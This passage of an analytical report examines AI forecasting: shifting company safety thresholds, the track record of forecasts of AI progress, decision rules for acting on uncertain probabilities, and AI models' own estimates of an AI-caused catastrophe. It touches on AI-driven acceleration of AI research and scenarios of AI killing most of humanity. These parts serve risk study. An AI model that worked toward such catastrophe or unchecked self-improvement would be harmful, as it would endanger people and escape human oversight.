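A forecast must also specify what counts as crossing the threshold. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and it took 25 days to go from thinking that Astra might be Critical to calling it Critical. METR notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were similarly cautious about biological risk. A question about when a company will be unable to rule out a dangerous ability may resolve much earlier than one about when somebody demonstrates it. Planners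 should normally use the first date, because the danger is already present by the second.

### Thresholds and promises that change

A forecast can also lose its meaning when a company changes its policy. In its 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk because persuasion did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not at all convinced by this argument. After the change, a question about when OpenAI would rate a model High in persuasion could no longer resolve as its author intended.

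The company also reduced its four levels to two by removing Low and Medium. This changed little in practice, as every capable model was already at least Medium, but *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that the lower levels had helped people think about how capabilities were growing. Those levels could also have given forecasters intermediate results to check. In April 2026, Google DeepMind instead added lower "tracked" levels for some risks.

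Promises about what to do at a threshold can change too. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A forecaster could have correctly predicted when a model would cross a threshold and still been wrong about whether a pause would follow.

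Many commitments are also too vague to forecast. SaferAI assessed the policies of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) and found that vague commitments made it hard to predict what companies would do or tell whether they had kept their word. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every point would score 54% in the assessment, three times the median.

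Forecasters can protect themselves by asking two questions. One is when outside testers will find that a model has the ability described in a company's policy as it stood on a given date. This question is more useful for deciding when to build a safeguard. The other is what the company will announce or do, which is the sort of question AI Digest asked about OpenAI's risk levels in a 2025 survey. It is more useful for deciding how far to rely on the company.

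### Do forecasts change decisions?

An accurate forecast achieves nothing if it doesn't affect what anyone does. In 2026 a forecaster who had once led the rankings on Manifold, a prediction market site, argued that donors should stop funding forecasting. The forecaster estimated that effective altruists (people who try to find the most effective ways to do good) had put nearly $100 million into it, and thought this was enough to expect results as visible as fewer malaria deaths or more hens out of cages. The forecaster said that most of the money had gone to websites, tools and tournaments, and that it was hard to name an important decision that had improved as a result.

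The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of the use is confidential. He claimed the institute had informed AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities and advised senior American security officials, but could not share the details. In his best public example, which was more modest, a large funder told the institute that forecasts from one of its tournaments had helped persuade the funder to pay for better tests. The forecasters had predicted that AI models would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, and that progress on those tests would not settle disagreements about AI's effects.

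The private cases may well be real, but outsiders can't check them. The institute has shown some to its donors, who are better informed than the public but have already paid for the work. The chief executive and the critic both acknowledged a personal interest. The chief executive's job depends on such funding. The critic would gain status if people valued forecasting more, which makes the criticism somewhat more credible.

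A forecast can influence decisions without improving them. A company that had timed its safeguards by the institute's median forecast of when AI would match top virologists would have been at least five years late. The institute's chief executive admitted that experts and superforecasters often underestimate AI progress, and that the institute was still trying to identify whom to trust.

His argument about scale is harder to dismiss. Governments and donors are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy. If forecasts made $10 billion of that spending 1% more effective, the gain would cover the $100 million. But nobody has measured how much forecasts improve this spending, and the effect could be zero or negative.

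The director of the Swift Centre, which runs forecasting workshops for governments and companies, thinks forecasters have concentrated on the wrong problem. He used to advise ministers at the British Treasury, and in his experience officials often don't know which risks to examine, so a precise answer to somebody else's question is of little use to them. A minister's staff may also send back a document as too technical if it contains percentages. He sees more value in two people discovering in a meeting that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart and having to explain why.

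This diagnosis is plausible, and it fits the swine flu decision of 1976, when advisers never learned how much their private estimates of the odds differed. But it would be hard to test, because an improvement in discussion leaves even less of a record than a forecast does. The director also had a stake in it, because he had struggled to find funding for the kind of workshops he recommends.

A trial could provide better evidence than any of these accounts. A government department or a donor could ask staff to write down a decision and their reasons, then show a forecast to a randomly chosen half of them and see how many change their minds. This would measure the forecast's influence within months. It would take much longer to find out whether the changed decisions were better, especially if they concerned rare disasters.

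The Jamuna scheme in Bangladesh shows that forecasts can have a visible effect when people agree in advance how to use them. River forecasts triggered the release of UN money on a known date, under a published rule. An AI company could similarly commit, for example, to starting work on a safeguard once independent forecasters see more than a 10% chance that a model will need the safeguard before it could be ready. Outsiders could then check whether the forecast had exceeded 10% and whether the work had begun.

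## The record of AI progress forecasts and how to act on it

If a company agrees to start work on a safeguard once forecasters see more than a 10% chance of danger, it needs events they give a 10% chance to happen about one time in ten. Enough forecasts of AI progress have now resolved to check whether forecasters are that reliable. They often underestimated progress on AI tests, but overestimated some other things.

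### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts for predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants went through four stages of discussion, which the institute designed to encourage accurate forecasts and reasons that would improve other people's forecasts. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether the most accurate short-run forecasters held distinctive views on long-run risks.

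By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
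| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes for superforecasters and 600,000 for experts. The experts in each field expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts' greater accuracy may therefore be partly due to a general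 optimism about technology.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple baselines, which assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Most Covid-19 models had also failed to beat a "no change" baseline. The institute explains that many of the tournament's questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. A planner who forecast no change in AI test scores would still have been badly wrong.

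The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is roughly the difference between an average forecaster and one in the top sixth. There was weak evidence that the median beat a baseline that assumed no change, but it did not beat one that assumed the trend would continue.

The institute also compared people's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero, so a planner can't use the short-run scores to decide whose long-run estimates to trust. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, 2022) had warned before the tournament that feedback on such risks comes slowly and that good short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

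One of the questions that resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* shows that only five domain experts answered, compared with about 30 superforecasters. If Bostrom does affirm it, that will be stronger evidence that those five people forecast well than that AI experts in general do.

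### The AI Digest survey of 2025

People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress to the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, so they were not typical of AI researchers or of the public. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. An analysis published by Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives these results:

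| Question | Value at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
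| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 24% around the time of the survey. Anyone who knew this had to predict a gain of only 16 percentage points. On Cybench, some respondents didn't extend the existing trend, and many thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores because the scores would attract scrutiny.

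The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure. Many respondents also expected revenue to only double or triple in a year, which would have brought it from the true figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to at most $19.2 billion. It grew almost fivefold. The same people expected the public to become much more concerned about technology than it did, so they did not underestimate everything to do with AI.

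The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' official risk levels. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from Low to Medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from Medium to High in biological and similar risks. All three happened. The Brier score for these forecasts is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49)/3, or 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the group, and a company's decision to raise a risk level is not a measurement of its models' effects. The laboratory trial in the same year, for example, found that novices gained little from the models it tested.

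Respondents who expected very capable machines by 2030 made short-run forecasts about as accurate as those of respondents who expected them later, so, as in the tournament, short-run results did not settle the disagreement about the long run. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much they matter.

### How AI 2027 fared

Some well-known predictions overshot. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies fully automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timing was close to the lead author's median forecast when they began writing. The details are specific guesses, any of which could be unlikely. The scenario gives no probabilities, so its accuracy can't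 be measured with a Brier score.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measures that could be quantified was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. For example, the scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the prediction.

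This 65% depends on several choices, including giving each category of prediction equal weight. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew nearly as fast as expected. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 66% of the pace on the group's original graph, but at 104% of the pace after the group corrected an error in the graph. The scenario also did badly on how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the graders said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start.

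A planner could have used the grade to correct the scenario. At 65% of the predicted pace, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so it placed the advance between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

But the group's forecasts soon moved the other way. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

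METR's investigation of Anthropic changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues much more. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). METR thought that AI had caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The group now expects AI systems that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

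This evidence comes from one company, and outsiders cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Still, the findings seem to have surprised METR's staff. According to the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

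### Why forecasters missed

Forecasters do well when the future resembles the past, but AI progress has sometimes changed speed. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast, *Biological Anchors*, shows how much one outdated rate can matter. Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train an AI system as capable as a person, then calculated when developers could afford it. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* finds that she was nearly right about spending and the price of computing. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the later estimate was 3 times. She had based her figure mainly on one study of image recognition and acknowledged spending less time on it than on the others.

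Because of this error and some smaller ones in the same direction, she expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. If developers need a trillion times as much effective computing power as they had in 2020, reaching it would take log(10¹²)/log(3.6), or about 22 years, at 3.6-fold growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. Correcting only the figure for algorithms raises growth to about 8.3-fold and shortens the wait to 13 years, so that error accounts for most of the difference.

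A forecaster who makes such a mistake will be too slow on every question that depends on it, so a list of ten misses may contain only one independent error. The tournament's AI results have this problem. Suppose each probability in the first table is the chance the forecasters gave to at least as much progress as occurred. For a well-calibrated forecaster, such figures are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the questions are independent, the chance that four of these figures add up to s or less is s⁴/24, for s up to 1. The superforecasters' figures add up to 0.389, and the chance of a total that low is about one in 1,000. The domain experts' figures add up to 0.985, for which the chance is about one in 25.

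However, if all four results had the same cause, they count as only one question. A well-calibrated forecaster would then average as low as the superforecasters about one time in ten, and as low as the domain experts about one time in four. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because mathematics problems and questions about long texts test different skills, but the same general advances in language models improve performance on both. The calculation is also rough because it treats a group's average as one person's forecast.

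Lists of failures also exaggerate the problem by leaving out the forecasts that held up. If a forecaster gives each of 200 events a 2% chance and four of them happen, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a list of only those four would make the forecaster look foolish. Alexander points to one such list and adds that in summer 2026 top forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, that year. This counts against them, but to know how much, one would need to check all the events to which they gave about a 5% chance.

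More complete collections of forecasts contain both overestimates and underestimates of progress. *2025 in AI predictions* includes several overestimates. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted 32 milestones, and concludes that their predictions were about right overall. It was published soon after ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't cover the faster progress since 2024.

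Selective reporting can't explain the tournament's results, though, because the institute chose the questions in 2022, before anyone knew the answers. The tournament, the test of virology knowledge and METR's findings at Anthropic all suggest that forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI systems can do. Nobody has a good estimate of how large this error will be next time. Raising every forecast to allow for it would have made the forecasts of public concern less accurate, as it would have for the novice trial.

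### Correcting a forecast for the forecaster's record

Suppose a safeguard costs 5 and would fully prevent a loss of 100. By the cost-loss rule, it is worth building if the probability of the loss is above 5%. A forecaster puts that probability at 2%, so, taken at face value, the forecast means the planner should wait. But of 50 earlier events to which this forecaster gave 2%, four happened, or 8%. If the new event is like the earlier ones, its probability is nearer 8%, and the planner should build the safeguard now. This correction, called recalibration, replaces the forecaster's stated probability with how often past events given that probability happened.

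Four events out of 50 gives a rate of 8%, but the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 19%. If the events were independent and each really had a 2% chance, four or more would happen less than 2% of the time. The record is therefore good evidence that the forecaster's figures are too low, but it isn't enough to establish that the right figure is above the 5% threshold.

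The correction is much weaker if the misses share a cause. Suppose the 50 events can happen only if a new way of training AI works, and there is a 25% chance that it will. If it does, each event has an 8% chance. A forecaster who gives each event a 2% chance (0.25 × 8%) is exactly right. Yet four or more will happen about 14% of the time, because the new method, if it works, often leads to several of the events. A perfect forecaster could therefore easily have produced the record that looked damning.

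The planner then has to ask whether the cause will also affect the next event. If the new training method works and the next event depends on it, 8% may be the right figure even though the forecaster made no mistake. But if the forecaster already took the method's success into account when giving the latest 2%, multiplying that figure by four would count the success twice.

A correction can also become outdated within months, as the early-2026 grading of *AI 2027* partly did.

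The forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters are even harder to correct. They gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that happened, but a correction would also require data on the other AI outcomes they put at about 10%, including those that did not happen. Too few questions have resolved for that.

### Finding where the decision changes

A planner who doesn't know how far to correct a forecast can instead ask how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. In the example, the safeguard is worth building if the probability is at least 5%, so the stated 2% would have to be too low by a factor of at least 2.5. Judging whether the forecast is that far off is easier than estimating the true probability, and two people who disagree about the forecaster may still agree about what to do.

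If w is the chance that the figure should be 8%, and otherwise 2% is right, the planner should use a probability of

0.08w + 0.02(1 − w) = 0.02 + 0.06w.

This is above 0.05 when w is above 0.5, so she should build only if she thinks the correction is more likely than not to apply. If the figure might instead be as high as 20%, w only has to be above one-sixth.

Doubt about a small probability tends to raise the figure a planner should use. A forecast of 2% can be at most two percentage points too high, but it can be many points too low. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* similarly warns against treating a forecast's weaknesses as a reason not to worry, since the danger may also be greater than the forecast suggests. This doesn't justify arbitrarily high estimates, and a planner who has seen a forecaster repeatedly exaggerate small risks should lower the figure.

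### Preparing early and buying information

The planner may also have choices between building the whole safeguard and doing nothing. Suppose she can spend 1 on preparation now and a further 4 to finish the safeguard if a warning appears. A warning comes in time before 80% of real disasters, and a false one comes in 5% of cases where there would have been no disaster. If p is the probability of the disaster, the expected cost of preparing is

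1 + 4[0.8p + 0.05(1 − p)] + 0.2p × 100 = 1.2 + 23p.

The first term pays for the preparation, the second for finishing the safeguard after a true or false warning, and the third for disasters that come without one. The expected cost of each option at different probabilities is:

| True probability | Do nothing | Prepare, then wait for a warning | Build now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5 |
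| 2% | 2 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 8% | 8 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 20% | 20 | 5.8 | 5 |

Preparing is the cheapest option at any probability from about 1.6% to 16.5%, so a planner doesn't need to decide between 2% and 8%. At 0.5% or 20%, preparing costs 0.8 more than the best option, but doing nothing would cost 15 more at 20%, and building now would cost 4.5 more at 0.5%. Someone who distrusts every forecast could choose preparation just because it limits this extra cost.

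The result depends on getting a warning in time. If that happens before only 20% of disasters, the expected cost of preparing rises to 1.2 + 80.6p, and preparing does not have the lowest expected cost at any probability. This is a serious concern for AI because developers can use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it. METR found that unreleased models were behind the acceleration at Anthropic. A government that plans to prepare and wait therefore needs a way to learn about such models.

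It can also pay for information. Suppose the planner cannot prepare and thinks 2% and 8% are equally likely to be right. Her overall probability is 5%, so doing nothing and building now both have an expected cost of 5. If she learned from a study which figure was right, she could do nothing at 2% (a cost of 2) and build at 8% (a cost of 5), for an average cost of 3.5. The study is worth up to 1.5 if its result arrives in time. If she can prepare, as in the table, the study is worth nothing, because she should prepare whichever figure is right.

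More forecasts may not provide much new information. AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes how they can do research in half an hour that would take its author a week. But Alexander notes that AI forecasters, like people, have underestimated AI progress, so they may share people's mistakes. New measurements, such as the novice trial or METR's investigation inside Anthropic, are often more useful. METR's report influenced the November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues more than any other single factor.

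Plans can also allow for different arrival dates for superintelligence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, which discusses the reaction to METR's report, Zvi argues that a good plan should work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 but should have a fallback if it takes longer. He thinks automated AI researchers are somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027, and worries that some people now treat the earliest date as the expected one. A government could follow this advice by first funding safeguards it can finish within a year, while keeping some money for research that would produce results only later.

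### The cost of constant hedging

Preparing for every forecast threat is also expensive. In the table, preparing for a threat whose true probability is 0.5% costs 0.8 more than ignoring it. Preparing for 40 such threats adds about 33 to the expected cost, enough to build six complete safeguards. If some of the 40 have a probability of 8% and the planner can't tell which, preparing saves about 5 for each of those and wastes 0.8 on each of the others. Preparing for all 40 is then worthwhile only if at least one in seven has the higher probability.

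The true cost of preparing is often higher because someone has to pay for the work again when staff leave or software changes. Repeated false alarms can also make officials stop listening to warnings. Some hedges place large burdens on other people. Lifland and colleagues, for example, conclude from their new forecasts that developers should pause or greatly slow their most advanced work. Every month of a pause delays whatever benefits the next models would have brought, whereas working out in advance how to verify a pause would cost very little.

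Planners can reduce these costs by favouring preparations that help with several threats, such as a team that can investigate an AI system's behaviour and shut it down. They can also give each preparation an end date and renew it only if new evidence justifies doing so.

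## Probabilities of an AI catastrophe

How much to spend on hedging against the worst AI outcomes depends on how likely they are, and published estimates differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of AI models' forecasts of global catastrophes. At its launch in September 2026, the models' forecast was a 6% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by the end of 2050. The median expert forecast a few months earlier was 2%. According to the institute, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

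### How the dashboard works

AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one number. It includes only one model from each family. At launch, the four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model estimates the probability of each event over periods ranging from six months to the rest of the century. The main forecast is the median of the four estimates.

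A catastrophe means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. The models forecast catastrophes from any cause and, separately, those with AI as the "proximate cause". That phrase is ambiguous, so the models' forecasts may differ in whether they include, for example, a nuclear war started by an AI system's false alarm.

The human figures come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answered similar questions in May and June 2026.

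| Event | AI models (median) | Experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' and experts' forecasts differ mainly on AI. Subtracting the AI figure from the total for 2050 leaves 2.5 percentage points for the models and 2.2 for the experts, so their estimates of the danger from nuclear war, natural pandemics and other causes are similar. Subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate of this remaining risk.

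The models also disagree with each other. Their probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four answers is the average of the middle two, and neither of those can be above 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the models therefore gave between 4.5% and 7.5%, and only Opus 5 was close to the human experts.

The forecasts imply that the risk of an AI catastrophe will rise and then fall. The models gave a 0.01% chance of one within 12 months. Their later forecasts are equivalent to about 0.28% a year from 2031 to 2050 and 0.14% a year from 2051 to 2100. If they are right, governments still have several years to build safeguards before the period of greatest risk. But AI forecasters have been least accurate about timing, so planners should rely on this pattern less than on the total probability.

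Other well-known estimates are hard to compare with these. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. "P(doom)" is a common nickname for such estimates. Hubinger's estimate covers a much more extreme event and a shorter period than AIRO's, so the two disagree by more than the difference between 10% and 6%. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk sensibly.

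### Forecasts conditional on AI progress and policy

AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI's abilities. Each model first forecasts the highest score that any AI system will have on the Epoch index six months later. The median forecast for March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecasts the risk again, assuming a higher score that it gives only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. This assumption multiplied the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by 1.42, raising it from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%.

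The expert panel considered a much larger difference in AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
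| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures let a reader separate the panel's view of AI progress from its view of the danger. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities, the panel's overall figure of 2% by 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, because 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. A reader who accepted the panel's conditional figures but thought rapid progress 80% likely would get 4.2%, which is closer to AIRO's 6%. Since experts have often underestimated AI progress, raising the probability of rapid progress is easier to defend than multiplying the 2% by some factor.

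The white paper published with AIRO also contains preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios. These would be the most useful to officials, but they have the weakest support. Even a correct conditional forecast does not necessarily show what effect a law would have, and AI models have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

### The record of AI forecasters

The case for taking AI models' forecasts seriously rests mostly on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting. Some of its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and others from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. On 5 September, the Metaculus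 Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, had its first AI winner, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The comparison with superforecasters is weaker than it sounds. They last answered ForecastBench's questions in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical method to estimate how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although earlier research found that teams do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the institute also acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

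Some AI systems may also be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for questions taken from prediction markets, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten the price. An AI system could therefore have roughly matched that median on these questions just by copying the price. AIRO's models can't copy a price for an AI catastrophe in 2050, because no active market offers one.

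The systems that matched superforecasters are different from those on AIRO's dashboard. The best of them, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Because this gap is small and AIRO's models are recent, those models may well forecast next year's elections or interest rates about as well as superforecasters.

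Conditional questions are harder for AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such questions about a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026 and found that they did significantly worse. The models seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. Experts told Alexander that the models had probably improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a better test.

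More capable models can do worse at some kinds of forecasting. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, showed AI models the rising part of simulated epidemics and asked for ranges of future case numbers. The more capable models gave worse ranges because they extended the accelerating growth past the point where the epidemics declined. When cases grew linearly before a similar fall, the more capable models did better. Real data on Covid-19, house prices and hyperinflation gave similar results. In one case, Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end Brazil's 1980s hyperinflation but followed the trend anyway, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

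The problem did not appear on yes-or-no questions, the format AIRO uses for catastrophes, and the models were older than AIRO's. Still, anyone who forecasts an AI catastrophe has to judge whether AI's rapid progress will continue. A model that extrapolates growth too readily could overestimate the risk, just as human forecasters who expected slow progress may have underestimated it.

No forecaster, human or AI, has a scored record on catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity. Agreement among AIRO's models is weak evidence, because two companies trained all four, probably on much of the same text. That text presumably included many of the published human estimates, so the models' forecasts could be repeating a consensus instead of adding independent evidence.

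### Testing conditional forecasts in a strategy game

Conditional forecasts about the real world are hard to score because if a law passes, for example, nobody sees what would have happened without it. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, develop technologies and fight wars.

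A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns, up to turn 270, such as whether a civilisation's treasury will exceed a certain amount. To test a forecast about causes, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the game continue. In their pilots, they turned one civilisation into a republic or gave it 500 extra gold.

Suppose 70% of the civilisations that choose to become republics are rich by turn 120, compared with 40% of the others. The gap may exist only because rich civilisations tend to choose that form of government. If the researchers turn the others into republics and the share that become rich rises from 40% to 45%, the true effect of becoming a republic is five percentage points. A model's prediction of 70% for the altered games would therefore reflect the correlation rather than the effect.

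The pilots have only early results. On average, each of nine models forecast slightly better when told about the change. Lee and colleagues also gave Opus 4.5 a question worded as a conditional but with no real change. The model's Brier score hardly moved, from 0.169 to 0.165, so it was not merely reacting to the wording. They describe this part of the work as a demonstration, and it is too small to rank the models.

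The game could also test forecasts of rare disasters in a way that a single run of the real world can't. Lee and colleagues propose replaying the same position many times with different random events. If a civilisation collapses in 50 of 10,000 replays, the true probability is close to 0.5%, and a forecast of 2% is clearly too high.

A good result in Freeciv would not show that a model understands AI risk, because the game has fixed rules and simple computer opponents, whereas the danger from AI depends on how people and AI systems adapt to each other. A bad result would be more informative, because officials have little reason to trust a model's forecast of what a law would do if the model can't distinguish an effect from a correlation in a game.

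### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimated probabilities of an AI catastrophe. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024 and reposted it in 2026 because they considered the newer estimates no more rigorous.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Restricting the release of open AI models burdens the people and companies that would have used them, so a government that does this has to explain why. If its reason is a forecaster's probability, the forecaster must be able to justify the number to a sceptic, which someone giving odds on a horse race doesn't have to do. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three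 ways to justify it.

The usual way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and their estimate might change by 20% if they choose a different set of drivers. Political events are less alike, but a country leaving the eurozone still has something in common with other withdrawals from treaties. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

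A forecaster can also derive a probability from a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes works out that a suspect is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel, so he can calculate the chance of catching the suspect at the next house. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how AI, companies and governments will behave over several decades.

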